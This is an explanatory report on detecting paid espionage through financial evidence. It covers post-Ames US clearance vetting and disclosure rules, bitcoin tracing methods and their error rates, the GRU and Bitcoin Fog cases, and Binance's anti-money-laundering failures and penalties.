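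| Credible information that the person has excessive debts or unexplained affluence | November 1989, when a colleague reported his spending |
| Signs that the person could have disclosed secrets known to have reached a foreign power | As early as 1987 or 1988, if the CIA had listed who knew about the lost cases |

The last reason is the most useful against a spy nobody suspects, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the money. The joint CIA and FBI unit could have used it to request bank records for all 29 people on its shortlist.

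The CIA could have obtained Ames's bank records under an older law, but its security officials didn't know that. The new power is harder to overlook because everyone with a clearance signs a form about it. Banks must also respond within 30 days, although most of the delay in Ames's case was inside the CIA.

A senior official must approve each request. If the agency certifies that disclosing the request could interfere with an investigation, the bank can't tell the customer about it. But these requests don't override the law that keeps tax returns confidential, so investigators who want to know about a spouse's income or a second job may have to find out another way.

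The order also lets an agency ask the Treasury to search its databases as part of any background investigation, even without suspicion. The search covers currency transaction reports, reports of cash crossing the border, reports of foreign bank accounts, and smaller transactions that a bank has flagged as possible money laundering. Such a search at any review of Ames after February 1986 should have found both of his large cash deposits.

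### The disclosure form

The order requires more disclosure from employees with regular access to especially sensitive secrets, including the identities of covert agents and details of certain codes, intelligence collection systems and nuclear weapons designs. They must report their own finances and those of their spouse and dependent children at every background investigation. Agency heads can also require some of them to report every year.

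The standard form, SF-714, asks about loans and safe deposit boxes, according to ClearanceJobs' *Financial Disclosure Report Required for Some National Security Positions*. Ames kept his cash in a safe deposit box. The form would also have covered his wife Rosario's finances, so the couple would have had to document her supposed fortune or lie about it in writing. It might have missed the Zurich account in her mother's name, because the only relatives it covers are spouses and dependent children.

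Clinton's order gave officials 180 days to design a form and decide who should complete it, but parts of the government took much longer to use it. According to the U.S. Army's *SF 714*, the Army began with a small group in the summer of 2011, following a 2009 Defense Department instruction. The department set a deadline of the end of 2012 for full use, more than 17 years after the order. Hanssen never filed a disclosure form, although he worked for the FBI for more than five years after the order was signed.

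The order also relies, less firmly, on colleagues, who "are encouraged and expected" to report information that raises doubts about another employee's clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Why You Should Always Self Report an Inheritance* (2020) describes a hypothetical colleague on a modest salary who wears an expensive Rolex, and suggests that most people with clearances wouldn't get involved. If that's right, the tip about Ames was unusual, and an agency can't count on getting another one.

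### From periodic reviews to automated alerts

Agencies used to repeat background investigations at fixed intervals. *Personnel Security*, a chapter in the 1997 report of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy, gave the interval for a Top Secret clearance as no more than five years. By 2017, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, backlogs had stretched the interval to six years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for a Secret clearance. A spy whose first payment arrived just after a review could spend freely for years before the next one.

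In January 2017 an amendment to the 1995 order required continuous evaluation of everyone eligible for access. Agencies now meet that requirement through continuous vetting, in which a computer system regularly checks records about each enrolled person and sends an alert when it finds a possible problem. A security officer then decides whether the alert needs further investigation.

Most agencies use a service run by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* quotes DCSA's then director, William Lietzau, listing credit reports, suspicious financial transactions, criminal records, international travel and counterterrorism databases among the main sources. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Cleared contractor employees must still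 submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

The Treasury's records of Ames's deposits went unused for years because the CIA had no names to search for. Continuous vetting allows the government to check everyone who holds a clearance without waiting for a leak or a tip.

By the spring of 2026, 78 per cent of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials overseeing the reform. The council says that people in national security positions were already enrolled. Most of the others hold public trust jobs that don't involve national security, or low-risk posts. The council still rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor", because delays to planned improvements limit what continuous vetting can do.

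Jones notes that even with automated checks, people with clearances must still report certain events themselves under a directive called SEAD 3. ClearanceJobs advises them to report an inheritance, and describes a case in which the details of a man's finances had little bearing on his clearance because both the money and his use of it were lawful. A prompt report can also spare an honest employee an investigation like the CIA's 1988 inheritance inquiry.

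The 1994 Act and the original 1995 order predate cryptocurrency. The consent covers records held by a "financial institution", so whether it covers a particular cryptocurrency exchange's records depends partly on whether the law treats that exchange as one. If employees hold the keys to their own wallets, there may be no institution with records to request.

### What the alerts find

In the last three months of 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts for every hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that period. An actionable alert contains information that is new to the agency and needs review. At that rate, a workforce of 10,000 would generate about 450 a year.

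Jones cites a GAO finding that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. For later quarters, Jones estimated the totals by measuring the bars on an official chart that doesn't print the numbers. By this estimate, alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025, fell to about 50,000 in the autumn, and were at about 53,000 in early 2026. The council hasn't explained the fall.

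These figures should be read with some caution. GAO found that 86 per cent of the continuous vetting data it examined from seven agencies for spring 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete, though it may not have tested the alert counts, which come from DCSA.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour three years earlier than the old system for people in high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk positions. If the estimate is right, the reform has made it much easier to find ordinary problems such as arrests and unpaid debts. The estimate doesn't show how well the system finds spies. The council publishes no breakdown of alerts by type, so the public can't tell how many concern money or unexplained affluence. Lietzau's example of a success was a case in which police, after an alert, arrested a person with ties to known or suspected terrorists.

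Known spies are so rare that nearly all alerts must concern something else. Herbig's data include 67 people who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015, or between two and three a year. At 50,000 alerts a quarter, fewer than one alert in 75,000 would concern one of these people, even if each of them had triggered one. There are presumably other spies who haven't been caught, but there would have to be thousands of them to account for more than a tiny share of the alerts.

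### Why debt is easier to see than wealth

The 1994 Act treats debt and unexplained affluence as equally good reasons to request someone's records. The U.S. Army's *Financial Considerations*, which sets out a guideline for deciding who may hold a clearance, also lists both as concerns. Heavy debts may tempt someone to sell secrets, and unexplained wealth may come from having sold them.

Credit reports are much better at showing debt than wealth. They list loans, credit cards and missed payments, but they don't normally show savings, salary or anything bought with cash. The CIA's 1990 credit check on Ames showed nothing unusual. His house had no mortgage to appear on the report, and lenders don't see heavy credit card spending as a bad sign if the customer pays the bills.

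The KGB's money probably made Ames look like a safer borrower. A credit check in early 1985 might have revealed his debts, but the KGB's first payment to him was enough to clear them.

The imaginary records clerk with $68,000 in hidden income shows the same effect. Her total debts fall from $153,000 to $111,000 over the two years in which she receives the money. An automated system that checks for missed payments or rising debt would register steadily improving finances.

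Her credit history contains a clue, but only when compared with her pay. In the third year she repays $37,000 of her debts from take-home pay of $40,000, which leaves her $3,000 to live on. Her agency knows her salary and could make this comparison automatically. Such a check would also flag people who had sold a house, received a gift or married someone with a good income, so investigators would need to check for these explanations.

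Bank reports are better evidence of hidden wealth than credit data because they can record the money arriving. A bank today might report a pattern like Ames's split deposits as suspicious, and continuous vetting could then link the report to the customer's clearance. So the weakness is more in credit data than in the system as a whole. But the system still depends on the spy using a bank and the bank noticing the pattern.

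The debt checks may also miss many future spies. Herbig found that money was a motive for 28 per cent of spies who began after 1990, down from 45 per cent of those who began in the 1980s. Some of those motivated by money will have wanted it without being in debt.

### Dishonest answers and honest staff

A spy willing to betray sources is unlikely to hesitate to lie on a form. The form may still deter some people, as Hanssen said it would have deterred him. It also forces a spy to choose a story and sign it, as Nicholson had to in 1995.

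Knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a separate crime. Like a tax charge, a false-statement charge lets prosecutors rely on bank records instead of revealing the stolen secrets. But investigators need those records first, because they can't tell a false form from an accurate one until they compare it with other evidence.

Honest employees bear most of the burden. They disclose their own finances and sometimes their family's, and an alert can delay their careers even if they have done nothing wrong. ExecutiveGov reported that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new jobs. These delays may be getting worse. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for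 the spring of 2026 shows that DCSA's backlog of alerts requiring further investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

Under the 1995 order, people who lose their clearance can receive a written explanation, see many of the documents, hire a lawyer at their own expense and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency can withhold any of these protections if it certifies that providing it would damage national security. The protections apply only after an agency has decided against someone, so they do little for an employee whose alert is still waiting for review.

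Many financial alerts probably concern ordinary hardship, such as a divorce or medical bills. They are false positives in a search for spies, but they can still be useful if the agency responds with help. The Moynihan commission wanted agencies to spend more on helping employees in difficulty, and the 1995 order requires agencies to tell staff where to get help with their finances. Nobody knows whether such help would have stopped Ames. If employees expect to lose their jobs over an alert, they have more reason to hide their debts, including from the people who could help.

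## Russian military intelligence's bitcoin and how investigators read a blockchain

In July 2018 a US grand jury charged 12 officers of the GRU, the Russian military intelligence service whose Soviet predecessor first paid Hanssen, with hacking offences connected to the 2016 presidential election. One of the 11 counts was conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had moved the equivalent of more than $95,000, mainly in bitcoin, to pay for servers, internet domains and other services. The money went to companies, but an intelligence service could pay a spy the same way, and investigators would trace the payment by the same methods.

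Bitcoin is a digital currency that people can send to each other without a bank. Its transactions appear on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. According to the indictment, the officers used bitcoin to avoid dealing directly with traditional financial institutions, which might have looked harder at who they were and where their money came from. But using bitcoin also put every payment on a public record, with no minimum amount like the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports.

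### One pool of money

The officers bought services under false names. They registered dcleaks.com, a website for stolen documents, as "Carrie Feehan" of New York, and for other purchases gave nonsensical addresses such as "usa Denver AZ". They used hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase, to avoid leaving a central record of their purchases.

They weakened this precaution by managing the payments through a few dedicated email accounts. One of these, "gfadel47", received hundreds of payment requests from about 100 other accounts. Around 1 February 2016, it received an instruction to send exactly 0.026043 bitcoin to a particular address, and a matching transaction soon appeared on the blockchain. Investigators had similarly compared Ames's deposits with his meetings, but this match was much closer. Both the exact amount and the 34-character recipient address matched,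 so coincidence is hardly possible.

The officers also paid for different parts of the operation from the same funds:

| Where the bitcoin came from | What it paid for |
|---|---|
| The GRU's own bitcoin mining | The registration of dcleaks.com, through a Romanian company |
| The same mining, through an address controlled by "Daniel Farell" | Servers and domains for emails designed to steal passwords |
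| A single address, in March 2016 | A service that hides a user's location, which the officers later used to log in to the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0" |
| What remained at that address, in April 2016 | A Malaysian server that hosted dcleaks.com |

The last two payments connect DCLeaks with Guccifer 2.0, two names the officers used to release stolen documents. "Daniel Farell" had also renewed a domain that was written into malware on the Democratic National Committee's network. The U.S. Department of Justice used the mining operation as its example of this shared funding when it announced the charges.

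Mining means using computers to check and record bitcoin payments in return for newly created bitcoin. A sponsor that mines its own bitcoin doesn't need a bank or a currency dealer to supply the money. Newly mined bitcoin is easier for outsiders to trace to its origin than the KGB's banknotes were, because the blockchain shows when it was created and which address received it, though not that the GRU owned the computers.

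It is unclear from the indictment's account of the payments whether the emails led investigators to the bitcoin or the bitcoin led them to the emails. The emails seem more likely to have come first, because each request contained an address that an investigator could look up. The account also refers throughout to "the Conspirators", without specifying which officer sent which payment. As SiliconANGLE (2018) pointed out, the accused live in Russia and are unlikely to stand trial, so no defence lawyer has had the chance to challenge the tracing.

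### Inputs, outputs and change

A bitcoin address is a string of letters and digits that works like an account number. Each address has a private key, a secret code that the owner needs to spend the bitcoin there. A wallet is the software or device that holds the keys to one or more addresses. It can create new addresses for free, and nobody checks the owner's identity.

The blockchain shows the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses of every transaction, but no names. Judge Randolph Moss of the federal court in Washington called bitcoin transactions "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public" in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) on whether a jury could hear tracing evidence.

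The inputs to a transaction are amounts the sender received earlier and hasn't spent. The outputs are the new amounts and the addresses that receive them. Stout, a consultancy, explains that each unspent amount is indivisible, so the sender has to spend all of it and send any remainder back to an address of their own. In the same way, a customer who pays for a $6 lunch with a $10 note gets $4 in change.

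Suppose investigators know that someone rented a server from a company that takes payment at address C. They look up the payment and find two transactions. The figures are invented, and the 0.001 bitcoin missing from each transaction is the miner's fee.

| Date | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B | 0.6 to C and 0.199 to D |
| 9 March | 0.199 from D | 0.198 to E |

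Investigators first try to group addresses by owner, a step called clustering. Under the common-input rule, they assume that all the inputs to a transaction belong to one person, because the sender needs the private key for each. If addresses A and B both supply inputs to the same transaction, they probably have the same owner.

Under the change-address rule, output D probably belongs to the customer, because wallets often create a new address for change and D had never appeared on the blockchain before. The company's address, C, had already received many payments. The amounts also support this reading. If the server had cost 0.199 bitcoin, either A or B alone would have covered it, and the customer would not have needed to combine them. The cluster now consists of A, B and D.

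On 9 March the change moves to E. Investigators recognise E as a deposit address at an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. If the exchange has checked its customer's identity, it can supply a name. That name may apply to the whole cluster, including payments made long before the customer opened the account. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) calls labels that connect an address with a real person or business the most valuable asset in cryptocurrency forensics.

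However, the exchange's customer may not be the person who rented the server. The owner of D could have been cashing out the change or paying somebody else. Investigators would need to ask the customer what the payment was for, or find other evidence.

### How clusters go wrong

If investigators in the server example had taken C for the change address, they would have added the server company to its own customer's cluster, along with every address the company had ever combined with C. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that rules that merge addresses based on a single transaction can join unrelated users in this way.

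Some researchers avoid the change-address rule for this reason. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) used only the common-input rule, after removing transactions that appeared to mix several people's money. Starting from addresses reported in online trading frauds, the researchers identified 69 clusters containing 1,563 addresses. Additional rules would probably have linked more addresses, including more that belonged to innocent people.

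The common-input rule can fail too. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied a version of it to Cardano, another cryptocurrency. This rule and a second one produced about 19.2 million and 18.5 million clusters separately, but only 8.8 million together. Some of the merged clusters were suspiciously large. The researchers thought false links were probably responsible, since some software can build a transaction with several people's signatures.

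A safer method looks for repeated public keys. A public key is the shareable counterpart of a secret private key, and one public key can produce addresses in several formats. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes a method called KeyLinker that groups such addresses. It never groups addresses wrongly, because a shared public key proves mathematically that the same private key controls them all. But it can't connect addresses if their owner used a different key for each.

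### Stablecoins and the power to freeze

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency. Tether's USDT, for example, is meant to be worth one dollar. Most USDT moves on blockchains such as Ethereum and Tron, which keep a running balance for each address, as a bank does for each account. An ordinary transfer has one sender and one recipient, and any money the sender doesn't spend stays at the same address, so investigators have no combined inputs or change addresses to analyse.

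This makes a single payment easier to follow but gives investigators fewer ways to show that two addresses have the same owner, so they have to look for other clues. For example, an Ethereum address needs a little of that blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and whoever supplied it may be the owner or know who is. Two addresses that regularly send money to the same exchange account may also have the same owner.

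Stablecoins also have an issuer, unlike bitcoin. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze the USDT at an address without the private key. *העליון*, a 2026 report by the Israeli news outlet Arutz Sheva, describes a case in which investigators suspected that the proceeds of investment fraud had collected in a wallet holding more than $10 million. Israeli police asked Tether to help freeze it. A district court cancelled the freeze, but the Supreme Court restored it, ruling that the police could ask foreign companies for voluntary help.

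If Tether froze a payment to a spy, the spy would have to give up the money or explain to somebody where it came from. The freeze alone wouldn't reveal who owned the wallet, and police would have to find the address before the spy moved the money.

### What weakens the trail

Mixing services pool many customers' cryptocurrency and pay it out again, so an observer can't easily match deposits with payouts. Customers can also combine their payments in one joint transaction, known as a CoinJoin. This undermines the common-input rule, because the inputs belong to different people who each sign for their own.

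A mixer hides its customers from the public, but not necessarily from its operator. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (2026), users of the early centralised services had to trust an operator who might keep records or cooperate with the authorities. *Mixed Signals*, by Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues, studies real data from one such service and notes that it collected identifying information about its users. Police who seize a mixer's servers may be able to undo some of the mixing.

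Moving money between blockchains can also break the trail, because an investigator has to match a payment on one ledger with a payment on another. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes recent growth in services that let users swap cryptocurrencies without handing them to an intermediary. Without an intermediary, investigators may have no customer records to request. Privacy coins such as Monero also hinder tracing, because their ledgers hide the sender, recipient and amount.

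Investigators can sometimes trace cryptocurrency to its destination without learning who has it. Alona Katz, head of the Brooklyn District Attorney's cryptocurrency unit, told the investigative journalism network ICIJ that her team continually traces stolen savings to services in Ukraine that swap cryptocurrency for cash. The tracing software often can't identify the business or its street address, so victims almost never recover their money.

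Investigators have still recovered money from people who knew how to hide it. Roman Sterlingov, a Russian and Swedish citizen, ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the jury that convicted him of money laundering also awarded the government about 1,354 bitcoin from a Bitcoin Fog wallet. The government also kept $349,625 and several cryptocurrencies from accounts at Kraken, an exchange. These included Monero, whose hidden ledger did not protect coins held in an account that the authorities could seize.

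Prosecutors can also take money from people they have no prospect of arresting. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts et al*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the forfeiture of 145 accounts over alleged North Korean hacks. It was a default judgment, so nobody had contested the government's tracing.

### Tests against known owners

To measure how often clustering goes wrong, researchers need addresses whose owners they know, and these are scarce. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) called for a standard set of verified data so that investigators could report error rates with their findings, as in other branches of forensics.

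*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) used data from three criminal services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the online black markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. It compared the services' real addresses with those identified by Chainalysis, the largest company selling tracing software.

MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange reposted from the publication Blockhead, put the common-input rule through a much harsher test. It converted transactions from ten pools run by Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, into bitcoin-style joint transactions and then applied the rule. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) reports an older test, by a researcher named Nick, that used about 37,000 wallets.

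| Test | Addresses wrongly included | Addresses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nick, about 37,000 wallets | Not given | 31 per cent on average |
| Lubbertsen and colleagues, three seized services | Less than 0.5 per cent | About 5 to 75 per cent |
| MEXC, ten converted mixer pools | At least 7 per cent | At least 18 per cent |

*Ghost Clusters* found that Chainalysis rarely included an address that didn't belong, which reduces the risk of false accusation. Even so, if 0.5 per cent of its labels were wrong, a cluster of 10,000 addresses would contain 50 that belonged to someone else. The clusters can also give investigators an incomplete picture. For one of the services, Chainalysis had found only about a quarter of the addresses. That share changed over time, and the researchers found it difficult to generalise when they added a second tracing company.

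*Hazy Transparency* objects that police had seized the three services long before the test, so the companies that build tracing software already knew about them. A test on familiar cases may make a tool look better than it would on new ones. This is a fair criticism, but the paper's own test isn't a realistic alternative, since it acknowledges that the rule's assumptions "do not hold at all" for Tornado Cash. Its writers had also contributed to a legal brief criticising the tools. The paper's stronger point is that an investigator may not know whether the rule works for a new service.

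None of these tests closely matches the case of a spy's wallet. The 2025 and 2026 tests covered services with many customers, whereas a source might use a handful of addresses and receive a few payments a year. Nick's test probably comes closest because it covered individual wallets, but it is the oldest, and people's habits and software have changed since.

### The Bitcoin Fog ruling

Before Sterlingov's trial, his lawyers asked Judge Moss to exclude evidence based on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. They called it "junk science" with no known error rate. According to an opinion article in CoinDesk (2023), Elizabeth Bisbee, the company's expert witness, had said she knew of no published evidence that Reactor was accurate, and the company judged its accuracy by customer feedback.

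The defence also had a 41-page report by an expert from a rival tracing firm owned by Mastercard. She argued that Chainalysis's labels were "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete". But Fortune (2024) reported that Mastercard withdrew her testimony that February, telling the court that her own data was "unverifiable and unauditable".

On 29 February 2024 Moss allowed the evidence. He accepted that some of Reactor's rules hadn't been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors. But he found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, "if anything, conservative". He also noted that anyone could check a particular cluster against the public blockchain with pencil, paper and hours of work.

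That check works well for the common-input rule, but Reactor also uses behaviour patterns that Chainalysis associates with particular services. A court order published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy shows that the defence received a more detailed account of these patterns only after the government's experts had written their reports. An outsider can see every transaction on the blockchain and still not know exactly why a company has labelled an address as Bitcoin Fog's.

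Moss could let the jury hear the evidence only if he found it "more likely than not" that the methods were reliable and would help the jurors. The jury then had to apply a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, to decide whether Sterlingov was guilty. It convicted him, and Moss sentenced him to 150 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*.

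The appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026. Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, reported that the judges found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer reliable enough. That finding may not have been about Reactor, because Bloomingbit's *US Appeals Court Hears Bitcoin Fog Appeal as Crypto Jurisdiction Test Emerges* says the judges examined a different technique at the hearing, the FBI's "IP overlap analysis" of internet connections.

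### Who held the keys

Even a perfect cluster shows only that the same person or group could spend from several addresses, not who that was. People can share private keys, thieves can steal them, and an exchange usually holds the keys for its customers. Receiving suspicious money proves even less, since anyone can send cryptocurrency to an address without the owner's permission.

The case against Sterlingov therefore rested on more than clustering. In its summary of a 2021 ruling, the legal research service Midpage lists payments for the mixer's internet domain, recovery details from Google accounts, and small test transactions from his account at the exchange Mt. Gox. This evidence linked a person to the mixer, which the tracing had mostly connected with other addresses.

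How much of this extra evidence investigators need depends on what they want to do. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) points out that an unreliable finding might not justify a search, and in some countries a court might then exclude whatever the search turned up. A finding good enough for a search might still be too weak for a conviction. A probable cluster could be a useful lead for spy-catchers, provided they don't treat it as proof.

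Investigators tracing a bitcoin payment to a spy have to identify both the spy and the intelligence service that paid. If the spy cashes out through an exchange that checks identities, investigators may learn the spy's name quite easily. The service is harder to identify, particularly if it mined the bitcoin and never used an exchange. Investigators would then have a named person with unexplained income from an unidentified wallet, and they would need something like the "gfadel47" emails to show who had sent it. But if the same wallet had also paid for a server they already knew belonged to the GRU, the blockchain could link the payment to the GRU.

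## Binance and the reporting duties of exchanges

An exchange can name the owner of an account only if it has asked who its customers are. From July 2017 to August 2021, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, let people open accounts with only an email address. An intelligence service could have paid a source through such an account, and investigators who traced the money to Binance might not have found a name. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion.

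### From sign-up to subpoena

Suppose a foreign service sends a source $3,500 in USDT, and the source sells it through an exchange that follows the rules. The exchange already knows the source's name, because it asked for identity documents before opening the account.

When the money arrives, the exchange checks the sending address against sanctions lists and against the labels that tracing companies give to known criminals, mixers and hacked funds. This works only for addresses that somebody has already identified. A new address that the GRU funded with its own freshly mined bitcoin would probably pass.

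If the payment comes from another exchange, the travel rule requires that exchange to send the names of the sender and recipient with it. A sponsor paying from its own wallet avoids the rule because no firm is sending the money.

The exchange must also watch for suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), the Treasury bureau's settlement with Binance, sets out the American rule. An exchange must report transactions totalling $2,000 or more, usually within 30 days, if it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. Payments of $3,500 a month from an unknown wallet to a government clerk might fit the last description, but so might the transactions of many people who trade cryptocurrency as a hobby. A single payment of a few hundred dollars falls below the minimum.

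Investigators who already suspect the source can find the report in FinCEN's database. If they have only traced the money across the blockchain, they can subpoena the exchange for the account owner's identity.

### What Binance left out

FinCEN examined Binance's conduct from July 2017 to July 2023 and found failures at almost every step.

| Step | What FinCEN found at Binance |
|---|---|
| Identity check | Customers with only an email address could withdraw almost two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000 |
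| Screening | The company first hired a tracing firm in August 2018, a year after its launch, and couldn't check nameless customers against sanctions lists |
| Suspicious activity reports | It filed none, although FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions |
| Subpoenas | For years it tried to make American investigators promise to cover its legal costs before it would answer |

Binance admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account. The admitted facts include the most important failures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the company accepted customers without identifying them and never filed a suspicious activity report.

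Customers soon learned to stay under the two-bitcoin limit. BestMixer, one of the seized services in the *Ghost Clusters* test, used several Binance accounts to move more than $40 million in thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. Ames had kept most of his deposits below $10,000 for much the same reason. Bank staff could at least see that one named customer was making all of his deposits, but Binance had no names to link BestMixer's accounts.

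Some staff also warned customers about investigations. In 2019 Binance drew up a procedure for contacting its most valuable customers if the authorities took an interest in them. Employees were not to tell a customer directly to withdraw the money, but to give "a strong hint". If a spy had been such a customer, a discreet inquiry about his account could have alerted him, just as the CIA had feared that questioning Ames would alert him.

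Binance began requiring identification from new customers in August 2021 and let existing ones trade without it until May 2022. Even then, some customers came through brokers who ran their own accounts on the exchange. FinCEN found one Russian broker that still asked its users only for an email address.

FinCEN acknowledged that Binance often helped law enforcement agencies when they contacted it. But an agency has to know which account to ask about, whereas a suspicious activity report can draw attention to an account that nobody is investigating.

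### The penalty and the monitors

The published penalties overlap. Binance agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit $2.51 billion and pay a criminal fine of $1.81 billion, which together make up the $4.3 billion. FinCEN's penalty was $3.4 billion, but it counted $2.47 billion in payments to other agencies towards that amount and suspended $150 million, leaving $780 million to pay. The Treasury's sanctions office settled separately for $968 million, according to U.S. Treasury (2023), and some of the same money counted towards this settlement too.

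Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Binance also had to accept outside monitors, for three years under the plea agreement and five under FinCEN's order. Protos' *Binance faces renewed scrutiny as CFO exits amid compliance turmoil* gives the end dates as May 2027 and May 2029. FinCEN ordered a consultant to review transactions from 2018 to 2022 and identify those that Binance should have reported. The findings were due by May 2025, so a suspicious payment from 2018 could have reached FinCEN's database seven years late.

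In 2026 the authorities began to question whether Binance was complying with the agreement. PYMNTS's *Binance Sees Wave of Senior Compliance Staff Departures* (2026) relayed a report that employees handling sanctions, investigations and financial crime had left, and that the chief compliance officer wanted to leave. Binance attributed the departures to "natural turnover and performance management". On 19 April the Treasury asked for records and staff interviews about possible sanctions violations, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). The request followed media reports that Iran's government had moved money through the exchange.

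By the autumn the Justice Department was reviewing whether Binance had complied with the settlement. A senior official confirmed the review in an interview published in The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal*, but he didn't say that the company had broken the settlement. A breach could revive the original charges. Binance said in February that more than 1,500 people, about a quarter of its workforce, worked on compliance, but that figure doesn't show how many suspicious payments they find or report.

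### American and European rules in late 2026

The United States applies its older rules for money transmitters to exchanges, while the European Union has written new laws for cryptocurrency.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Must register with FinCEN, identify customers and report suspicious transactions | Must identify customers, report suspicions and hold a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) |
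| Travel rule | Transfers of $3,000 or more | Transfers of any size, since 30 December 2024 |
| Stablecoin issuers | The GENIUS Act of July 2025 makes licensed issuers subject to the Bank Secrecy Act | An issuer of a coin tied to one currency must be a licensed bank or electronic money firm |
| Anonymous accounts and privacy coins | Exchanges must identify customers, but no federal law bans privacy coins | Exchanges may not offer anonymous accounts or handle privacy coins from 10 July 2027 |

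The GENIUS Act, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, also requires issuers to be able to freeze their coins when they receive a lawful order. American investigators already rely on issuers to do this. Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* reproduces a Justice Department announcement that North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance on about 29 October 2026. Within weeks, with help from Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, the government had obtained a court order restraining more than $1.1 billion of the stolen money held in USDC. Binance had good reason to report the theft, but neither a spy nor a sponsor would report a payment between them.

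A 2024 European regulation on money laundering will ban privacy coins from licensed exchanges, though people will still be able to hold them in their own wallets. To cash out, a source paid in Monero would have to find an unlicensed buyer or first exchange it for another cryptocurrency. Binance has already stopped trading Monero, as it agreed to do while negotiating with FinCEN. Before that, it handled almost twice as much Monero as any other exchange.

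### Poland's vetoes

MiCA applies throughout the EU, but each country must pass a law giving a national regulator the power to license and punish firms. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has vetoed the government's bill three times.

Minfin, a Ukrainian financial news site citing Reuters, reported that he first objected because the law would have let the regulator block a company's website by administrative decision, without clear criteria. When he vetoed the third version in June 2026, he said he supported regulation but that the government had adopted only one of his 16 proposed changes. The government wanted the law quickly, especially after the collapse of Zondacrypto, the country's largest exchange, which had been linked to a Russian criminal group.

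Parliament failed to override the veto, and on 8 September the president submitted a second bill of his own, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Ustawa o kryptoaktywach. Sejm nie odrzucił weta* (2026). The finance ministry may instead wait for the EU to revise MiCA, but Winogrodzki's *Ministerstwo ma alternatywę po wecie prezydenta?* (2026) reports that experts warn this could take a long time.

Polish customers still face identity checks despite the dispute, because the travel rule applies directly in every member state and firms licensed elsewhere in the EU can serve them. But Interia's *Ustawa o rynku kryptoaktywów. Jest decyzja Karola Nawrockiego* reported a warning from Poland's financial regulator that Polish firms could lose the right to operate while foreign ones continued. If that happens, Polish investigators who trace a payment to an exchange will more often have to ask a company in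 another country for the customer's name.

### Millions of reports

American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes the reporting system, cites a FinCEN figure of more than 28.7 million reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, or about 78,000 a day. Most are currency transaction reports.

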